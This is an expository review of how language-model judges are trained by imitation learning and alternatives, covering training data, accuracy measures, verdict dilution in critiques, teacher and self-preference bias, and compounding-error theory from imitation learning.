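# Limits of imitation learning for evaluating outputs of language models

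## Automated evaluators and how they are trained

Large language models produce open-ended text, such as explanations, summaries, replies to customers and worked solutions. Increasingly, a second language model, called a judge, evaluates this text, usually by writing a response that ends in a verdict. Many judges learn to do this through imitation learning, in which developers collect the choices of an expert (here, an evaluator they trust) and train a model to reproduce them. Researchers disagree about how good a judge can become through imitation, and about whether other kinds of training make up for what imitation lacks.

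Human graders came first, and most researchers still treat their decisions as the standard. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, list the usual reasons for replacing them: people are slow and expensive, they tire, and they misread guidelines. Automated judges are much faster; Zhu, Wang and Wang (2023), in *JudgeLM*, reported that their smallest judge, with 7 billion parameters, evaluated 5,000 pairs of responses in three minutes on eight graphics processors.

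Automatic scores that need little compute existed long before that, but they mostly count the words that a response shares with a reference answer, which works badly for open-ended text. Zhu and colleagues give an example in which a band called the Rosslyn Mountain Boys released two albums, and the question is how many it would have produced had it made two more. One response is "4", and the other breaks off after "Rosslyn Mountain Boys produced". ROUGE-1, a word-overlap metric, gave the correct response 0.00 and the fragment 0.30, because the fragment repeats the band's name. The judge gave the correct response 10 and the fragment 1.

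The use of language models as judges has spread quickly. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus et al., 2026) examined 3,334 papers on text generation from four major conferences. Fewer than 1% used a language model as a judge before 2023, compared with 46% in 2025, while the share using human evaluation fell from 51% in 2020 to 43% in 2025. In medicine, *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) counted 7 studies in 2024, 81 in 2025 and 46 in the first two months of 2026. Human review remains more common in industry. In LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering*, a late-2025 survey with 1,340 responses, 59.8% reported using human review and 53.3% reported using language models as judges. LangChain sells evaluation tools and most of its respondents work in technology, so the figure for judges is probably higher than it would be for business as a whole.

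In medicine at least, most developers write instructions for a general-purpose model and use it as the judge without further training. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) found that 43 of 49 studies used a judge without medical specialisation. Training a judge can let developers use a smaller model. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, note that specialised judges match larger prompted models and resist some common biases better. A smaller judge is most useful when developers call it many times, for instance to supply the reward while they train another model or to choose the best of several candidate answers.

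### What goes in and what comes out

Singh and colleagues write the standard task as (Q, R₁, R₂) → (C, V). The judge receives a question Q and two responses, R₁ and R₂, and returns a verdict V, optionally with a critique C that explains it. *Direct Judgement Preference Optimization* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) adds an evaluation protocol to the input. The protocol describes the task and gives a rubric, an explicit list of the judging criteria.

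The prompt in *RM-OPD* (2026) tells the model to act as an impartial judge, shows it the question and the two responses, and asks for a short comparison inside one pair of tags, then a verdict of A or B inside another. A language model generates text from left to right, so the comparison can influence the verdict only if it comes first. JudgeLM writes its scores before its reasons, which lets users skip the reasons, but also means the reasons cannot have helped the model reach the scores.

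For an example that gives a judge more trouble, take the album question again and replace the fragment with something more tempting. Response A is still "4". Response B is now three fluent paragraphs on the band's history, which end by giving the total as six. Wang and colleagues distinguish three formats in which a judge might evaluate this:

- Pairwise comparison: which response is better? The right verdict is A.
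- Single rating: how good is this response, from 1 to 5? The judge sees A and B separately, and ought to give A a high score and B a low one.
- Classification: does this response meet a stated requirement, such as a correct final number? Yes for A, no for B.

Pairwise comparison is the most common format, and people too find it easier to rank two responses than to give one an absolute score. However, a pairwise judge may change its verdict when the responses swap places, which cannot happen with a judge that reads one response at a time. Pairwise judging is also slow when the judge supplies the reward for training another model. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that training with a pairwise judge took roughly six times as long as training with a judge that scores single responses. Pairwise labels can still train a single-response judge.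 *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used only such labels, rewarding the judge whenever its two separate scores came out in the right order.

The judges described so far are generative, meaning they write their verdicts in words. The older alternative, the scalar reward model, gives a response only a number. According to Ye, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Scalar Reward Model*, developers usually build one by attaching a small, randomly initialised layer to a language model to turn its internal state into a score. It might give "4" a score of 1.7 and the essay −0.4, and the higher score wins. Nobody can inspect the reason for either score. Ye and colleagues also warn that such a model readily learns incidental patterns in its training data, so if longer answers usually won in training, it tends to favour length.

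Terminology in this area is slightly inconsistent. *RightDiff* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses "LLM-as-a-judge" only for general models that are given a prompt, and calls trained generative judges "generative reward models". *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also uses the latter term. Despite the different names, the gap in performance was small in *RightDiff*'s comparison. Averaged over two benchmarks, the best prompted judge scored 79.6%, the best scalar model 79.1%, the best earlier generative reward model 78.3%, and *RightDiff*'s own model 81.1%. The prompted judge was a 2024 version of GPT-4o, so these results don't show how well the strongest current models can judge when prompted.

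### What the training data contain

The simplest training record for the album pair contains the question, the two responses and a label showing that a person (or a model used in place of one) preferred A. It does not include the reason for the preference.

A more detailed record also includes a critique, such as "Response B is detailed and well organised, but the band made two albums and would have made two more, so six is wrong. Response A gives the correct total. Verdict: A."

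For a third kind of record, the developer starts with the label and has a model generate the rest. The model judges the same pair several times, with some randomness in the sampling. Of eight judgments, for example, five might choose A and three B, and one of the three might complain that A offers no explanation while B is thorough. The developer then marks each judgment right or wrong by comparing only its verdict with the label, so a judgment that chose A merely for being brief gets the same mark as one that chose A after doing the addition.

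Critiques like the one in the second record are usually written by a model. Wang and colleagues explain that human critiques cost so much that datasets from human annotators typically contain only the verdict. Developers therefore ask a teacher model to judge each pair, and keep the outputs whose verdict agrees with the label. Wang and colleagues sampled 20 outputs per input from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, and Singh and colleagues used GPT-4o. Chen and colleagues had a much newer teacher, Qwen3.5-397B, annotate about 109,000 pairs without seeing the label, then discarded every example in which it had picked the wrong winner. Human critiques exist in small numbers. Of the 60,000 pairs that Li and colleagues assembled, 12,000 came with a human critique and 48,000 had only the label.

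When a teacher model writes the explanations in a judge's training data and human labels serve only to filter them, the judge mostly learns to copy the teacher's reasons. JudgeLM was trained without this human filter. GPT-4 wrote both the scores and the explanations for its 100,000 training examples, and the researchers checked and re-annotated only the 5,000 examples they kept for validation.

Labels can also come from sources other than people. Singh and colleagues took questions with known answers, sampled responses from a model, and paired one that reached the right answer with one that did not. Whitehouse and colleagues built many of their pairs by having a model write a distorted version of an instruction and then answer it, treating the result as the worse response to the original instruction. The first kind of label is about as reliable as the answer key, while the second depends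 on the plausible assumption that the response is in fact worse.

### Four ways to train a judge

For language models, imitation learning takes the form of supervised fine-tuning (SFT). SFT raises the probability of the example outputs, token by token, by penalising the model when it assigns them low probability. For the album pair, the example is either a critique that ends in A or just the verdict "A". The training set excludes judgments that ended in B.

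Preference optimisation also uses the discarded judgments. It takes two outputs for the same input and raises the probability of the preferred one relative to the rejected one. For a judge, each pair contains one judgment that ends in A and one that ends in B. The usual version, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains on fixed pairs with a logistic loss and needs no separate reward model.

Reward modelling uses preference labels, without critiques, to train a model that gives each output a scalar score. Training pushes the score of the preferred output above that of the rejected one, normally under the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring A to B is a logistic function of the difference between their scores.

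In reinforcement learning, the judge writes its own judgments during training and is rewarded for the good ones. In Whitehouse and colleagues' simplest scheme, a judgment receives a reward of 1 if its verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong, and training makes judgments with higher rewards more likely. This training is on-policy, meaning that the judge learns from what it currently writes, whereas in SFT it learns from recorded text written by someone else.

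SFT came first, and much later work builds on it. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) surveys trained judges, beginning with five general-purpose ones, each trained with SFT to distil a frontier teacher or human votes into a single model of 7 to 33 billion parameters. The later judges in the survey replace SFT with a preference or reinforcement objective, or add one after it. Chen and colleagues used a recipe typical of 2026. They ran SFT on 50,000 filtered judgments from the teacher, then had the resulting judge evaluate each remaining pair eight times, kept the pairs it got right between two and six times, and used 5,000 of those for reinforcement learning. This selection focuses reinforcement learning on pairs that are hard for the SFT judge but that it sometimes gets right.

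"Preference optimisation" can refer to preferences between responses or between judgments. In the more familiar use, the model being trained answers questions, and the preference is between two responses, such as "4" over the essay. When researchers train a judge, the preference is between two judgments of the same two responses, so a judgment that picks "4" is preferred to one that picks the essay. Both uses can appear in one paper. Chen and colleagues train their judge by reinforcement learning, then use its verdicts to supply response pairs for DPO on a separate model. Ye and colleagues apply DPO to the judge itself.

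The preference label over responses also determines which judgments count as right or wrong, and one label can produce several training examples. Ye and colleagues sample eight judgments for each pair of responses and form up to four contrastive judgment pairs, each with one right and one wrong verdict. When all eight judgments reach the same verdict, they prompt the model with two hints, one naming the correct winner and one naming the wrong one, and it writes a justification for each.

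### Measuring agreement

For comparisons and yes/no questions, the basic measure is accuracy, the share of verdicts that match the label. On pairs without ties, random guessing scores about 50%. A judge that always picks the first response also scores 50% if the test shows every pair in both orders.

Under consistent accuracy, a judge sees each pair twice, with the responses swapped, and gets credit only if it picks the right one both times. A judge that always chooses the first response therefore scores 0%, and one that guesses at random scores 25% on average. Consistent accuracies can look alarming because this chance baseline is lower than the 50% for ordinary accuracy. In experiments by Singh and colleagues, an untrained Llama-3.1-8B got 30.8% on competition mathematics with responses from weaker models, which is poor but a little better than chance.

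Papers do not all calculate accuracy the same way. Whitehouse and colleagues report accuracy for one random order of the responses on three of their benchmarks and consistent accuracy on the other two. Wang and colleagues run both orders and report the better result on most of their pairwise benchmarks. A gap of a few points between papers may therefore come from how accuracy was calculated.

Researchers usually evaluate a judge's ratings by their correlation with human scores, most often Pearson's, which is 1 when the two sets of scores lie on a rising straight line. Correlation ignores any constant offset, so if people give four responses 1, 2, 3 and 4 and the judge gives them 2, 3, 4 and 5, the correlation is perfect even though every score is wrong. The offset does little harm when the aim is to rank models, but it matters much more when a score of 4 determines whether something is released.

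The choice of whose scores to use as the reference matters at least as much. On a benchmark called BiGGen Bench, Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o's ratings correlated at 0.65 with human ratings and at 0.81 with GPT-4's. In JudgeLM's best-known result, Zhu and colleagues report agreement above 90% between the judge and its teacher, GPT-4, and compare it with a maximum of 82% between humans on another benchmark. The 90% figure measures how well JudgeLM copied GPT-4, so it does not show that JudgeLM agrees with people more often than they agree with one another.

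Raw agreement can also overstate how well a lenient judge performs. If 90 of 100 outputs are acceptable, a judge that approves everything agrees with the human reviewers 90% of the time but catches none of the errors. *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that Google recommends chance-corrected measures for this reason. The best known of these, Cohen's kappa, subtracts the agreement expected by chance and gives this judge a score of zero.

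Calderon and colleagues think the standard measures don't settle whether a model can replace a human annotator, since nobody has said what score is high enough, and a majority label hides disagreements among annotators. Their alternative compares the model with at least three human annotators on 50 to 100 examples and tests whether it does as well as a randomly chosen one of them, with some allowance for its lower cost. At least one model passed on nine of their ten datasets. The test takes a modest amount of work, yet few researchers do even a simpler version of it. Yang and colleagues found that only 16% of the 2025 papers checked a judge against human evaluation. Where they could compare the two, judges tracked human evaluation fairly well on overall quality but poorly on narrower criteria such as fluency.

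## What a judge learns by copying correct judgments

To train a judge on the album pair by SFT, a developer supplies a recorded judgment that points out the essay's error and ends in A. Let x stand for everything the judge reads (the instructions, the question and both responses), and let y₁, …, y_T be the tokens of the recorded judgment, with the verdict last. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, write the SFT loss as

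L = −Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where π is the probability the model gives to the next recorded token after reading the input and the recorded tokens before it. The loss is zero if the model gives every token a probability of 1, and it grows as any token becomes less probable.

Lowering this loss raises the probability of one exact text. It doesn't directly reward a judgment that makes the same point in different words, and it gives the tokens of "well organised" as much weight as the verdict. The formula leaves out judgments that ended in B.

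Leaving out the bad examples makes training more stable. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) treats SFT as a reinforcement learning objective with every negative-reward example removed. This objective has an upper bound, whereas pushing bad examples towards zero probability has no stopping point and can ruin the model. However, the SFT objective also rewards staying close to the source of the data, which for most judges is the teacher.

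### Wrong judgments can become more probable too

At each position, the probabilities of all possible tokens sum to 1, so raising the probability of the recorded token lowers the total probability of the others. SFT therefore discourages alternatives in general, but the loss has no term that specifically penalizes wrong judgments. If a wrong judgment is worded like the right ones, training can raise its probability too.

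Training a language model only on preferred replies can also make rejected replies more probable. In *ORPO*, Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) trained a model with 350 million parameters on only the preferred replies in a set of human-labelled dialogues. The rejected replies became more probable too, and sometimes ended up more probable than the preferred ones. In *SFT function learning*, Guo ran a similar experiment on a model with 2.8 billion parameters and tracked more kinds of text. The probability of preferred replies rose most, followed by that of rejected replies and then that of replies to unrelated prompts. Only the probability of random sentences that answered nothing did not rise.

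Guo also found that rejected replies stayed more probable than preferred ones throughout training. Ye and colleagues cite this result as a reason to distrust SFT for judges, but it is weaker evidence than it sounds because preferred replies gained more probability, which narrowed the gap. A difference in length could also explain the gap, since longer texts usually have lower total probability. Guo's conclusion that the model learns to produce the rejected replies "instead of" the proper ones also goes beyond the data. According to a note beside it, GitHub Copilot, a text-completion tool, wrote the half of the sentence that states this conclusion.

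Ren and Sutherland, who give the most careful account, trained models of 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 preferred replies and measured the probabilities of several other kinds of text every 25 updates. In their analysis, each update raises the probability of texts that the model treats as similar to the preferred reply and lowers the probability of everything else. Early in training the first effect was stronger, so less-preferred replies became slightly more probable. As the model fitted the preferred replies, the updates shrank, the first effect weakened, and the less-preferred replies became less probable. Scrambled versions of the preferred replies became less probable from the start. Ren's later *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) restates this account and cites several newer experiments that support it.

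Preferred replies to *other* questions in the training set, however, kept gaining probability on questions they did not answer, because the model was also learning them directly as answers to their own questions. This probably matters more for judges than for chatbots. "Response A makes an arithmetic error, so B is better" is wrong for the album pair but right for many other pairs, and a judge will see sentences like it throughout its training. The probability of that judgment on the album pair might therefore keep rising, while that of an ordinary bad reply would fall. This is an extrapolation, because none of these experiments measured judgments.

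A judge can improve even as its probability of giving a wrong judgment rises. Suppose A is the correct verdict, and an untrained model gives 20% of its probability to judgments ending in A, 20% to judgments ending in B, and 60% to text with no usable verdict. After training, the figures are 58%, 40% and 2%. The probability of a wrong judgment has doubled, but the share of usable judgments that are right has risen from 50% to 59%. Most of the rise in correct judgments came from learning to write judgments at all, and relatively little from learning to tell good responses from bad ones.

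### Shared wording and the diluted verdict

Ye and colleagues illustrate the problem with two judgments, roughly "Answer 1 has errors, so 2 is better" and "Answer 2 has errors, so 1 is better". They mean opposite things, and each is correct for some pairs of answers, but they share six of their eight words. If the training set contains equal numbers of both, every example raises the probability of the six shared words, while the two kinds of example have opposite effects on the numbers. Those effects cancel out until the model starts using the content of the answers to decide which one has errors. The model is therefore likely to learn the sentence pattern first. Ye and colleagues offer this as an intuition and did not measure the order of learning, though it fits Guo's hypothesis that a model may learn the simplest function that could have produced its training data.

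Real critiques are much longer than eight words. Wang and colleagues point out that only a few tokens in a critique determine the verdict, while the rest keep the text coherent, so a long critique may dilute the training signal for those few tokens.

A rough calculation shows how large the dilution could be. Suppose a judgment has 100 tokens, the last of which is the verdict, and loss is measured in nats (using natural logarithms). A judge that is guessing gives the right verdict a probability of one half, for a loss of 0.69 nats, and learning the verdict perfectly removes all of that loss. Suppose training also halves the loss on each of the other 99 tokens from 1 nat (a probability of 37%) to 0.5 nats (61%). That reduces the loss by another 49.5 nats. The verdict then accounts for 0.69 nats of the 50.2-nat reduction, or about 1.4%. Dividing the loss by the length of the judgment does not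 change this share.

In practice, the verdict token may contribute even less to the loss. During SFT, the model predicts the verdict with the recorded critique in its context, and the verdict is easy to predict once the critique has stated that Answer 1 has errors. The hard prediction is the earlier token where the critique first favors one answer. Most of the 0.69 nats come from that token, which is also only one among many.

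The dilution eases somewhat during training. Tokens that the model already predicts well produce small updates, so stock phrases soon stop diluting the updates from the decision. But a critic can phrase the same point in many ways, and training can't make the exact wording predictable. The tokens that depend on this choice of wording keep producing large updates that have nothing to do with which response is better.

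Developers can change the weights. *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* (2026) addresses the same imbalance in models that write long legal arguments followed by short answers. Its method averages the loss separately over the reasoning and the answer, then gives each average its own weight. With equal weights, the verdict's share of the gain in the example above would rise from 1.4% to 58%. Reinforcement learning doesn't automatically locate the decision. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) explains that the usual method rewards the judge only for its verdict but gives every token in the judgment the same credit, including the tokens where the judge chose its criteria.

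### Training on verdicts alone

The simplest way to remove the dilution is to delete the critique. In verdict-only SFT, the recorded output is just "A", so the whole loss comes from the verdict. With only two possible verdicts, raising the probability of A must lower the probability of B, which removes most of the first problem too. This training needs no teacher, because human preference labels are already verdicts.

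Judges trained this way can do well. Wang and colleagues tested two with 8 billion parameters, Skywork-Critic and OffsetBias, which averaged 77.5% and 76.7% on seven pairwise benchmarks. Two judges trained by SFT to write critiques, Prometheus 2 (7 billion parameters) and Auto-J (13 billion), averaged 69.0% and 65.6%. The judges also differ in base model and training data, so the critiques may not explain the gap.

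Wang and colleagues' own ablation is a cleaner comparison. They trained an 8-billion-parameter judge on a mixture in which 15% of the examples required a verdict without a critique. Including those examples raised its average pairwise accuracy from 76.3% to 80.9%, even though the judge still wrote critiques when tested. The gain on yes/no classification was only about one point, and ratings did not improve. Both versions also used DPO, so the experiment supports the dilution argument in general but doesn't isolate its effect on SFT.

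A judge that gives only a verdict leaves users no explanation to check, and it has to decide without writing out intermediate steps. The resulting loss of accuracy seems to vary a great deal. When Ye and colleagues removed the critiques from their judge, it did about as well on ordinary test sets but was less robust when they planted misleading patterns in the labels.

*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) compared three output formats for general-purpose judges that supplied rewards for training other models: critique then verdict, verdict only, and verdict then critique. No format was consistently best. In one medical setting, 69% of responses received tied rewards from a verdict-only judge, compared with 35% when the same judge wrote its critique first. Ties are a problem because they don't train the model to favor one response over another. In another medical setting with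 the same judge but a different model in training, the tie rates were 30% for verdict only and 31% for critique first.

### Copying the teacher's preferences

SFT on a teacher model's judgments passes on the teacher's preferences along with its skill. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested whether a judge trained on GPT-4's judgments comes to favour responses that GPT-4 wrote. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on different teachers' judgments of the same response pairs.

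Liu and colleagues' main test of bias used a filtered version of the OffsetBias dataset. In every pair, GPT-4 wrote the worse response, following instructions to go off topic, leave things out or include factual errors, and another model wrote the better one. A judge that favors GPT-4's writing will therefore score badly. They also measured ordinary accuracy on two sets of human preferences, MT-Bench and Arena-Human.

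| Source of the training judgments | MT-Bench | Arena-Human | OffsetBias |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained Mistral) | 57.1% | 46.2% | 32.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 69.5% | 56.5% | 26.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.5% | 56.5% | 36.0% |
| GPT-4 | 70.0% | 58.3% | 18.2% |
| GPT-4, corrected with help from GPT-3.5 | 71.5% | 59.8% | 39.1% |

Copying GPT-4 made the judge agree with people more often on ordinary pairs but made it much worse at rejecting GPT-4's bad responses. A developer who looked only at the first two columns would have missed this decline.

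A preference for one teacher's responses doesn't explain all of the OffsetBias result. Even the untrained model scored well below the 50% expected from guessing, probably because the bad responses were fluent and detailed. GPT-4's critiques in the training data tended to praise depth, citations and informativeness, so a judge that copied them may have learned to reward polish from any source. *Beyond the Surface*, by Chen, Wang and colleagues, warns that the usual measures of self-preference confuse bias with quality, since a strong model's responses may deserve their high scores. OffsetBias largely avoids this problem because the GPT-4 response in each pair is worse by design.

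To find out whether the bias came from the verdicts or the critiques, Liu and colleagues kept only the training examples on which GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 had chosen the same winner. The judge that copied GPT-4 still did worse on OffsetBias than the one that copied GPT-3.5, so some of the bias must come from the critiques. They conclude that some also comes from the verdicts, because filtering reduced the gap between the two judges from 8.7 points to 5.0 on one of their two training sets. On the other, the gap grew from 6.1 points to 7.3.

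The corrected data in the last row of the table came from a procedure that uses a second model, the assistant. The procedure first uses a reward model, trained on the pairs where teacher and assistant agree, to remove examples whose verdicts look unreliable. The assistant then lists serious flaws in both responses and rewrites the teacher's critique to account for them. Correcting only the verdicts gave 27.4% on OffsetBias, correcting only the critiques gave 33.5%, and doing both gave 39.1%. The final step was still ordinary SFT. This result and the one with Qwen2.5-7B as the teacher suggest that the bias came from the copied text and that imitation only passed it on.

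A related problem arises when the model being judged is the one that learned by copying. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether judges favour students trained on their own answers. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts, then trained separate student models on each set of answers. The three teachers then acted as judges and compared the students' responses to new questions.

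The preference leakage score is based on two judges and their two students. For each student, it takes the win rate given by the student's own teacher, subtracts the average of the win rates given by both judges, and divides the result by that average. The score is the mean over the two students. If each judge gave its own student 60% of the wins and the other judge gave that student 40%, the average would be 50% and the score 20%.

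With GPT-4o and Gemini as the judges, the score averaged 23.6% for Mistral students and 27.9% for Qwen students, with a maximum of 37.1% on one benchmark. The corresponding averages were 16.4% and 21.9% with Llama and Gemini, but only −0.1% and 1.7% with GPT-4o and Llama. The score detects only differences between two judges, so GPT-4o and Llama might have no such bias, or they might prefer the same outputs.

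The judges did not seem to recognise their students' responses. When asked to identify them, they did about as well as guessing, although a small classifier could tell the three students apart 82% of the time. Style explains part of the effect. In a follow-up with a newer Gemini judge, rewriting the responses to remove their characteristic style cut the score for the GPT and Gemini pair from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing their formatting cut it to 9.8%.

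The training method mattered too. For the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini, SFT on the teachers' answers gave a score of 23.6%, compared with 5.2% for DPO. The two groups differed in their training data as well as their loss function. The DPO students first learned from answers written by people, and then received only the teacher's preferences between pairs of responses. They never copied the teacher's own prose, which seems to be the source of most of the leakage.

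Together, the two studies suggest that a developer who uses one strong model, such as GPT-4, to write both a chatbot's training answers and its judge's training judgments risks teaching the chatbot that model's style and teaching the judge to prefer it. Neither study tested this full combination. Li, Sun and colleagues did train a new student on the answers of an earlier student, and the original teachers still favoured students trained indirectly on their own answers by 19% to 22%.

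### The maximum-likelihood reply

Defenders of imitation can answer most of these objections with a standard result. SFT is maximum-likelihood estimation, so it looks for the model that makes the recorded judgments most probable. *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (2024) notes that the expected loss is lowest when the model's distribution over outputs exactly matches that of the data. If every recorded judgment has the right verdict, a judge at that minimum gives wrong verdicts zero probability. Shared wording and dilution can slow training, but they don't change where the minimum is. On this view, a judge that has learned the sentence pattern but not the distinction only needs more varied data or a more capable base model.

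Wang and colleagues list results for FLAMe, a 24-billion-parameter judge trained by supervised fine-tuning on a large collection of human judgments. It scored 86.0% on RewardBench, a widely used pairwise benchmark, where GPT-4o scored 84.6%. On two other benchmarks it was about two points behind.

The result applies at the exact minimum of the loss, but a judge can come very close to that minimum while still making many mistakes. In the earlier example of a 100-token judgment, each of the 99 tokens other than the verdict still has 0.5 nats of loss after training. If the judge gives the right verdict a probability of only 90%, the verdict contributes 0.105 nats to the total of about 49.6 nats, or 0.2%. A developer watching the overall loss would hardly notice the difference between this judge and a perfect one.

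More training data doesn't always improve a model. *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* (2025) tested five models on factual questions and found that accuracy peaked at 240 training examples and often fell as the number rose towards 1,920. Judging is quite different from recalling facts, so a judge's accuracy could peak at a very different number, but the finding is a reason not to assume that a larger training set is safe. In *Beyond Log Likelihood*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025) argue that the standard loss, negative log likelihood, is the best choice for training a model from scratch but may not be for fine-tuning, which starts from a model that already knows a lot and often uses long, noisy examples. In their experiments, losses that give less weight to improbable tokens worked better when the base model was already strong at the task, and the standard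 loss worked better when it was weak. If they are right, some of the weaknesses attributed to imitation come from the standard loss.

The reply is weakest against teacher bias. Maximum likelihood recovers whatever process produced the data, so a perfect copy of GPT-4's judgments would include GPT-4's preferences. Filtering by human labels does not remove them, because it checks only the verdicts. Finally, the guarantee covers only inputs from the same distribution as the training pairs, but developers usually want a judge for responses from models that did not exist when those pairs were collected.

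## What the theory of imitation learning implies for a judge

Changed inputs are an old problem in imitation learning because a learner's choices can change what it sees next. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) trained programs to play a racing game and Mario Bros. by copying expert play. An expert driver who stays on the road gives no examples of how to get back onto it, so one bad turn can leave the learner in a situation its training didn't cover, where it may make more mistakes. They derived a bound on how much these mistakes can hurt performance, which grows with the square of the task's length. Whether the bound matters for judges depends on whether its premises hold for them.

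### The quadratic bound

The classical argument assumes the following:

- In the states that the expert visits, the learner departs from the expert's choice with an average probability of ε per step. A state is everything the learner sees before it chooses.
- The learner's choices affect which states it reaches later.
- After a mistake, the learner may reach states that the expert never visited. Nothing limits its error rate there, so in the worst case it gets every later step wrong.
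- Each of the T steps costs between 0 and 1, and the costs add up.

Until its first mistake, the learner makes the same choices as the expert, so it stays in states that its training covered. The chance that the first mistake comes at a given step is at most the error rate for that step, and these rates sum to εT. From that mistake on, the learner can incur a cost of 1 at every step, or at most T in total. The extra cost is therefore at most εT × T = εT².

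With ε = 0.001 and T = 20, the bound is 0.4, compared with 0.02 if each mistake affected only its own step. The learner reaches 0.4 only if all its errors fall on the first step. An average error rate of 0.001 over 20 steps then allows a 2% chance of a mistake on that step, which would ruin all 20. If the errors are spread evenly, later mistakes ruin fewer steps and the worst case is 0.21. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example by Kääriäinen that comes close to this. In it, a program predicts each item in a sequence from the one before, and its expected number of mistakes is 0.207 for these values.

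### Labelling the learner's own states

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell's remedy is an algorithm called DAgger (dataset aggregation). It first trains a learner to imitate recorded expert play. It then runs the learner, records the states the learner reaches, and asks the expert what to do in each. It adds the answers to the dataset, retrains the learner on everything collected so far, and repeats the cycle. In the racing game, the expert would show how to steer a car that has already left the road.

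Ross and colleagues show that a learner with error rate ε in the states it reaches itself has an extra cost of at most uTε. Here u is the most that one wrong choice can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. In the proof, control passes from the expert to the learner one step at a time. Each of the T handovers adds at most u times the error rate at that step. With u = 1 and the same ε and T as before, the bound is 0.02. DAgger's full guarantee adds a constant that does not grow with T.

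This linear growth depends on mistakes being recoverable. If one wrong choice can ruin everything that follows, u is as large as T and the bound is εT² again. Linear growth also requires an expert who gives good answers in any state the learner reaches, and a single model that can fit all those answers.

### Verdicts, critiques and rewards

A judge that outputs only a verdict takes one step. With T = 1 and u = 1, both bounds equal ε, so its errors cannot compound. Errors also don't build up across pairs, because the verdict on one pair does not change the next pair. Such a judge can still fail on unfamiliar responses, but its own mistakes did not produce those responses.

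When a judge writes a critique before its verdict, its context during SFT is a recorded critique, but in use it is the judge's own words. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. Suppose the judge of the album pair starts by miscounting the band's existing albums as four. If every critique in its training data counted correctly, its training included no example of what to write after a miscount. It may well add two, get six and prefer the essay.

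Compounding is therefore possible in a critique, but the quadratic rate does not apply if only the verdict matters. A wrong verdict counts as one error however many bad sentences led to it. The verdict can change only if the critique departs somewhere from what the expert would have written, and the chance of that over T tokens is at most εT. For the values above, imitation adds at most 2 percentage points to the rate of wrong verdicts. *Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) gives a quadratic worst-case rate for reasoning models that learn from a teacher's text, but applies it to the divergence between the student's and teacher's whole texts. That divergence grows at most linearly, by the same argument.

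Linear growth could still be serious, since at the same ε a 300-token critique has up to a 30% chance of departing from the expert's text. There is little evidence on how often such departures affect the verdict. In *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), judges listed the evidence for and against a claim before ruling on it. When a judge gave a one-sided verdict on mixed evidence, it had usually listed items on both sides, although two open-weight judges did so less often (27 of 58 cases and 13 of 37). A verdict therefore doesn't always follow from the text before it, so an early error may not affect the verdict, but a sound critique can also end in a bad one.

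*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* compares output formats and reports that judges that wrote the verdict before the critique were the most accurate in five of eight settings. A mistake in the critique can't affect a verdict that has already been written, so this result is compatible with compounding errors. However, five of eight is a weak pattern, and a comparison of formats can't show where in a critique the errors began.

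When a judge supplies the rewards for training another model, it influences the outputs it will later have to evaluate. If it slightly overrates long answers, the model learns to write longer ones, and the judge must then evaluate answers longer than any in its training data. T here is the number of training rounds, so errors can build up even if the judge outputs a single token each time. This drift is also not purely accidental, because training favours whatever the judge overrates, which leads to over-optimisation.

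### Why length may not matter

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, challenge the classical argument even for long tasks. Behaviour cloning is the standard name for training on recorded expert choices without further interaction, and with the logarithmic loss it is the same procedure as SFT. For an expert that always makes the same choice in the same state, they prove that the learner's expected reward falls short of the expert's by at most

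8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n

where R is the largest possible total reward, |Π| is the number of policies the learner could end up with, n is the number of recorded sequences, and δ is the chance that the bound fails. T does not appear. If a judge earns 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one, R = 1. If the logarithm were 25, then 10,000 recorded critiques would give a bound of 0.02, whether each had 20 tokens or 2,000. The logarithm for a real language model would be far larger, so these numbers only illustrate the formula.

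The proof considers whether the learner and the expert disagree anywhere along a whole sequence, rather than at single steps. Up to their first disagreement they have seen the same states, so the chance of a disagreement is the same whichever of them is in control. An error rate for whole sequences therefore carries over from the expert's states to the learner's without a penalty. The logarithmic loss summed over a sequence is the negative log-probability of that sequence, so minimising it controls this kind of error. The older analysis controls only the average error per step and has to multiply it by T.

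Foster and colleagues also prove that, under their conditions, no interactive method can improve on this result for every class of policies. Language models meet one condition by using the same parameters at every step. Another condition is that the total reward does not grow with length, which holds when the reward depends only on the verdict.

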